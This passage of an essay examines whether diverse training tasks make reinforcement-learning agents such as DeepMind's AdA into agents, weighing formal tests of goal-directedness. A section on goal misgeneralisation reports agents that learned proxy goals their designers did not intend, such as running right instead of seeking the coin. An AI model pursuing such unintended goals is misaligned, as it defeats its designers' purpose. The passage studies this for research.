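Both networks did have variety in one sense, since they met a very large number of situations. Whether these count as different tasks depends partly on how we describe them, since we could also treat Sokoban as one task with a random starting layout. Habits are also unreliable in both games, because a move can look good and cause a loss much later, and there are too many positions to memorise. This suggests that the structure of a task can matter more for planning than the number of tasks. In CoinRun, by contrast, planning far ahead would have helped an agent little, however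 many levels it met.

The Sokoban agents are better evidence than Leela that reward alone can produce planning, because they had no planner to imitate. Leela's policy network is trained to predict which moves a tree search will favour. Looking ahead is a good way to do this, and a network with a different training target might not have learned to look ahead.

Neither network had to discover the rules of its game during play. A push has the same effect in every Sokoban level, so the weights can store that effect. In XLand the rules change from task to task and may be hidden, so an agent that planned with them would first have to work them out and hold them in its memory. Training on diverse rules may be necessary for planning with newly learned rules, even though it isn't necessary for planning with familiar ones. AdA's behaviour doesn't show whether it plans with newly learned rules. To test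 this, researchers would have to find such a rule in AdA's memory, change it, and see whether AdA's route to the goal changed to match.

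## Goals, and what would count as agency

Most marks of agency, such as planning and searching for information, presuppose a goal. AdA receives goals, but whether it has any of its own depends on what it means to have a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for this. Nobody designed these tests for AdA, so applying them takes some inference.

### Two explanations of the same behaviour

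The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a system has goals to the extent that treating it as if it had them helps us predict what it does. He calls this strategy the intentional stance, and contrasts it with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics and how the system is built. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of his examples in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is a clear case for the intentional stance. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, can play well by reacting to each position without search, yet "it wants to win at go" is a far simpler description than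 a list of its weights.

By this standard, AdA has goals. The description "it is trying to hold a black cube" predicts much of what AdA does in Wrong Pair Disappears, and it is far shorter than the alternative, a list of millions of weights. The two-door agent is more like the thermostat, because its keep-or-switch rule is about as short as "it wants the food".

One reason to expect task diversity to matter for agency is that a new kind of task usually lengthens the mechanical description of an agent that can handle it, while the description in terms of a goal stays short. But a great variety of situations under one set of rules can have the same effect, as with AlphaGo, whose network learned only one game.

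Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a goal together with a tendency to take the best actions for reaching it. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that a system is an agent, after seeing its actions y and observations x, is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

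where $M_g$ is the probability of those actions averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and $M_d$ is the same average over devices.

One experiment compared two explanations for the moves of a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the goal explanation, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. Under the device explanation, it chose each move from its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the goal explanation as under the device explanation, so the probability that it was an agent was 0.999. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanation was much more probable. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It also counted as one when it changed targets halfway,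 but only if the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal.

Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which goals and devices the observer considers. The devices in their experiment remembered only one move. A device with a stored map would have been a stronger competitor.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper argues against tests that look only at what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock does the job perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

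Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75, choosing left gets it the cheese with probability 0.70. If the mouse learns of the change and switches to left, it is an agent by this definition.

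Further interventions show what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the mouse stops responding to how slippery the floor is once the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues say that a trained reinforcement learning policy is in general not an agent, because its weights are frozen and it will not adapt. They say the training process is an agent, because training in a changed world would have produced a different policy. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change.

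AdA's weights are frozen too, but it can still respond to such a change. Kenton and colleagues say that the mouse could learn about the ice from repeated trials, and AdA also gets repeated trials. When different objects produce the black cube in a new task, AdA can find them and use them on later trials. So AdA seems to qualify as an agent by itself, at least for the kinds of change that XLand contains. On this definition, agency requires little more than adaptation. But the simple keep-or-switch rule also qualifies, because it changes doors when the left door stops leading to food.

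The definition also helps to identify an agent's goal. Grigsby and colleagues' standard walking agent adjusted to new bodies but kept walking forwards even when it was rewarded for walking backwards. It responded to changes in how its actions moved it, but not to changes in how movement earned reward. By Kenton and colleagues' reasoning, its goal was to move forwards, although its designers had trained it to maximise reward.

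### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this definition gives only a yes or a no, and that the answer can change with the way the modeller labels the variables. They return to Dennett's idea and measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. Let U be the proposed goal, written as a utility function, and let $\pi_\beta$ be a policy that favours actions that promote U, with β setting how strongly. The measure for an actual policy π is

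$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\right]$$

where $h_t$ is the information available at step t, $a_t$ the action taken and |A| the number of possible actions. (This form covers Markov decision processes. The general definition covers other causal models.) The second term is the score for guessing at random, so the measure shows how much better the goal predicts the actions than a random guess would.

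In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on. It scores 0.19 if it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and 0.69 if it always does. The maximum for one choice between two actions is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

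Applying the measure to the two-door room, with food as the goal and five trials per episode, gives these scores.

| Policy | Food always on the left | Food equally likely on either side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always go left | 3.47 | 0 |
| Keep or switch, trying left first | 3.47 | 2.77 |

When the food never moves, the habit gets the highest possible score, because an agent seeking the food would also go left every time. When the food moves, the habit is wrong in half the episodes, and the goal of reaching the food doesn't help predict its choices. The keep-or-switch rule then scores on four trials out of five, since neither door is the better choice on the first. Telling a goal from a habit therefore requires varied test tasks, whatever the agent trained on.

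Doing well at an easy goal is also weak evidence that a policy is directed at that goal, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a grid world with a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four along each of two sides, the score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9.

How goal-directed AdA appears depends heavily on the choice of goal variable. If an observer measured only whether AdA ends up holding a black cube, across tasks with many different goals, AdA would barely seem to pursue that goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that for agents that take instructions, the proposed goal has to include the instruction. AdA would then probably score well, though they warn that the calculation may be intractable in complex environments.

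An observer's choice of variables can also make the score too high. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the proposed goal is to take exactly the actions it takes. The measure also reflects only the situations the policy meets, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if an early choice leads them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe their score as evidence of goal-directedness, and say that low scores don't rule it out.

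### The observer's choices

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition. It argues that searching for goals inside a network raises similar problems about what would count as a goal, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They use four conditions for agency, drawn largely from a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009): the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging any of the four, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame. For instance, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees meets the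 goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To dismiss that goal as trivial, we need a principle about which goals count.

The fourth condition is directly relevant to AdA. An observer can describe AdA as a rule that maps its memory and current observation to an action, and this rule never changes because AdA's weights are fixed. AdA can also be described as a rule that maps only the current observation to an action, which changes from trial to trial. Both descriptions are correct, but in-context adaptation appears only in the second, so an observer who prefers the first can say that AdA doesn't adapt at all.

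Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Even if they are right, not every judgement about agency need be arbitrary. Once an observer has fixed the boundary, the goals to consider and the test tasks, it is a matter of fact which of two agents scores higher. A claim about how diversity affects agency needs only that comparison. The observer still has to defend the choice of frame, and Abel and colleagues suggest judging frames by how well they predict and explain, a criterion close to Dennett's.

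### Goals of one's own

All the tests so far concern how a system's behaviour relates to a goal. Another approach, mainly from the philosophy of biology, concerns what makes a goal the system's own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar needs the sugar to keep its chemistry going, and if it goes without for long enough, it stops existing. On this account, the bacterium's goals come from its need to maintain itself, and a system without such a need has no goals of its own, however cleverly it behaves.

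AdA fails this test. If it never finds the black cube, its weights stay the same and its memory is still wiped on schedule. DeepMind's earlier XLand agents came slightly closer, since the training program replaced weaker agents with altered copies of better ones. But the program did the copying, and the agents did nothing to keep themselves running. AdA would still fail if it were trained on more varied tasks, because the added variety wouldn't make it depend on its own success to keep running.

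Many researchers require much less of an agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) accepts any goal for any agent, and describes the resulting definition as very weak, especially for living things. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the idea that agents are autonomous, meaning that things can be up to them. AdA's route to the black cube is up to AdA, although the choice of the cube as its goal is not.

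A fair requirement for agency is that a system can set and revise goals now, even if its original goals came from outside. Requiring all its goals to originate within it would be too strict, since animals, whose basic drives came from evolution, would fail too. AdA does a little goal-setting when hidden rules force it to make one object in order to get another, since nobody tells it to make the first. But that aim serves the final goal, which AdA can't replace. When Stooke and colleagues changed the earlier agent's goal halfway through a task, it pursued the new goal as if it had never had the old one.

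### The coin at the end of the level

In XLand, the designers supply the goal both as an input the agent can read and as the reward during training. Many other agents receive only the reward and have to learn a goal from it, and the goal they learn may differ from the one the designers intended.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on the usual levels, where the coin is at the far right, then placed it randomly. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal.

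The training levels had varied widely in layout, but this did not help the agents learn to go for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the levels, the agents became far more likely to go for it, and randomising its position in more levels strengthened the effect.

The incentive to go for the coin was tiny. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a baseline agent still got the coin in 55.5 percent of levels where it was placed randomly. At that rate, an agent that always ran right would miss fewer than one coin in a hundred when 2 percent of levels had random coins. Such a small incentive was enough, probably because going for the coin does no harm in the other 98 percent of levels.

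Agents in a maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers placed the cheese anywhere within a small region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on its location. They stopped only when the region was quite large.

Other work supports the main finding. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level could then find coins anywhere in it. The 2023 study reproduced the failure. Its standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1 percent of levels, little more than the baseline, and often ran past it. The same study reports a remedy other than diverse training. A method called ACE learned to seek the coin by continuing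 to learn on the new levels without reward information.

The agents' goals could be hard to identify. In CoinRun, one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. The estimate was highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two parts had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin, so an observer would infer the goal "move right" from the agent's behaviour but "reach the wall" from its reward estimates.

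In another game, the agents needed keys to open chests, and only chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. This is the nearest any of these systems comes to having a goal that the designer did not supply, but the agents did not choose it either; they acquired it from the conditions of training.

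These results separate two effects of diversity. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent needs varied training to acquire robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions. They checked whether Orseau's test could distinguish robust skills from memorisation by applying it to constructed examples in a grid world. The test gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent both to a policy that reached the goal wherever it was and to one that reliably went to where the goal used to be. It gave 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere.

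By that test, varied layouts can turn a device into an agent by replacing a memorised route with a general skill. Varying the coin's position then changes which goal the agent learns. One that learns to run right rather than seek the coin is still an agent, even though its goal is wrong. But CoinRun agents have no memory of the current level, so neither kind is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

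### From adaptation to agency

The argument for the larger claim would be roughly that varied tasks make a network adapt, and that to adapt it has to find things out, keep track of how its world works and use that knowledge to reach a goal. On this view, a system that does all this is an agent, so varied tasks produce agents.

The second step does not hold in general. Raventós and colleagues' transformers learned new regression tasks from examples without acting on anything. Their predictions did not influence the next example, so there was nothing to gain from seeking information and there were no effects to take into account. MacDermott and colleagues' measure allows an answer to count as an action and low error as a goal, because their framework covers prediction tasks. But by that standard, a spreadsheet that fits a line through some points is also an agent, which makes the term much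 less useful.

Agency also doesn't need every kind of diversity, since the chess and Sokoban networks each learned to look ahead under a single set of rules. Diverse tasks don't reliably produce even adaptation. The Alchemy agents trained by reward alone failed to adapt, and so did the plain recurrent network trained on AdA's tasks.

When training by reward did produce an agent that explores and then uses what it finds, the training combined diverse tasks with a memory that lasted from one attempt to the next, episodes long enough for information to be useful, and a reward that covered the later attempts. Changing one of these other conditions while keeping the tasks the same could change the behaviour a great deal, as changing the lifetimes of Lange and Sprekeler's grid agents did. One could as reasonably say that long horizons produce agency as that diverse environments do. The environmental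 complexity thesis doesn't show that diversity produces agency either, since it assumes an agent already exists.

### Agency by degrees

The best reply to these objections is to claim only that diversity raises the degree of agency when the other ingredients are present, not that it is necessary or sufficient. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea that artificial agents can have different degrees of agency to Wooldridge and Jennings. In 1995 they distinguished a weak notion of agency, which covers autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses and taking the initiative towards a goal, from a stronger one that adds such things as belief, intention and obligation. AdA has most of what the weak notion requires, but it is much less clear that "belief" or "intention" describes anything in it.

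In the two-door room, the graded claim is true. Suppose one agent trains with the food always on the left and learns to go left, while another trains with food that moves and learns the keep-or-switch rule. In a room where the food moves, the first agent scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure and the second scores 2.77. Without memory, or with only one trial per episode, the second agent also scores 0 however often the food moves, so diversity raises the score only when the agent also has memory and more than one trial.

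Orseau and colleagues suggest that their test could help designers build environments in which systems do well as agents rather than as devices. Environments with varied tasks are an obvious candidate because fixed habits fail in them. MacDermott and colleagues' measure adds up over decisions, however, so an agent could score as more goal-directed merely because its tasks were longer. A fair test would train agents that differ only in the range of their training tasks, then score them all on the same held-out tasks with the same proposed goals. AdA's designers compared their task pools by reward, but an agent can earn more reward by moving more precisely, without being more goal-directed.

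A single score for agency could also hide changes in opposite directions. XLand's varied goals taught its agents to pursue whatever goal appeared in the input, and to drop it as soon as the input changed. This makes them better at pursuing goals across changed circumstances, but it also makes them more obedient, which people who think an agent must have its own goals would hardly count as progress toward agency.
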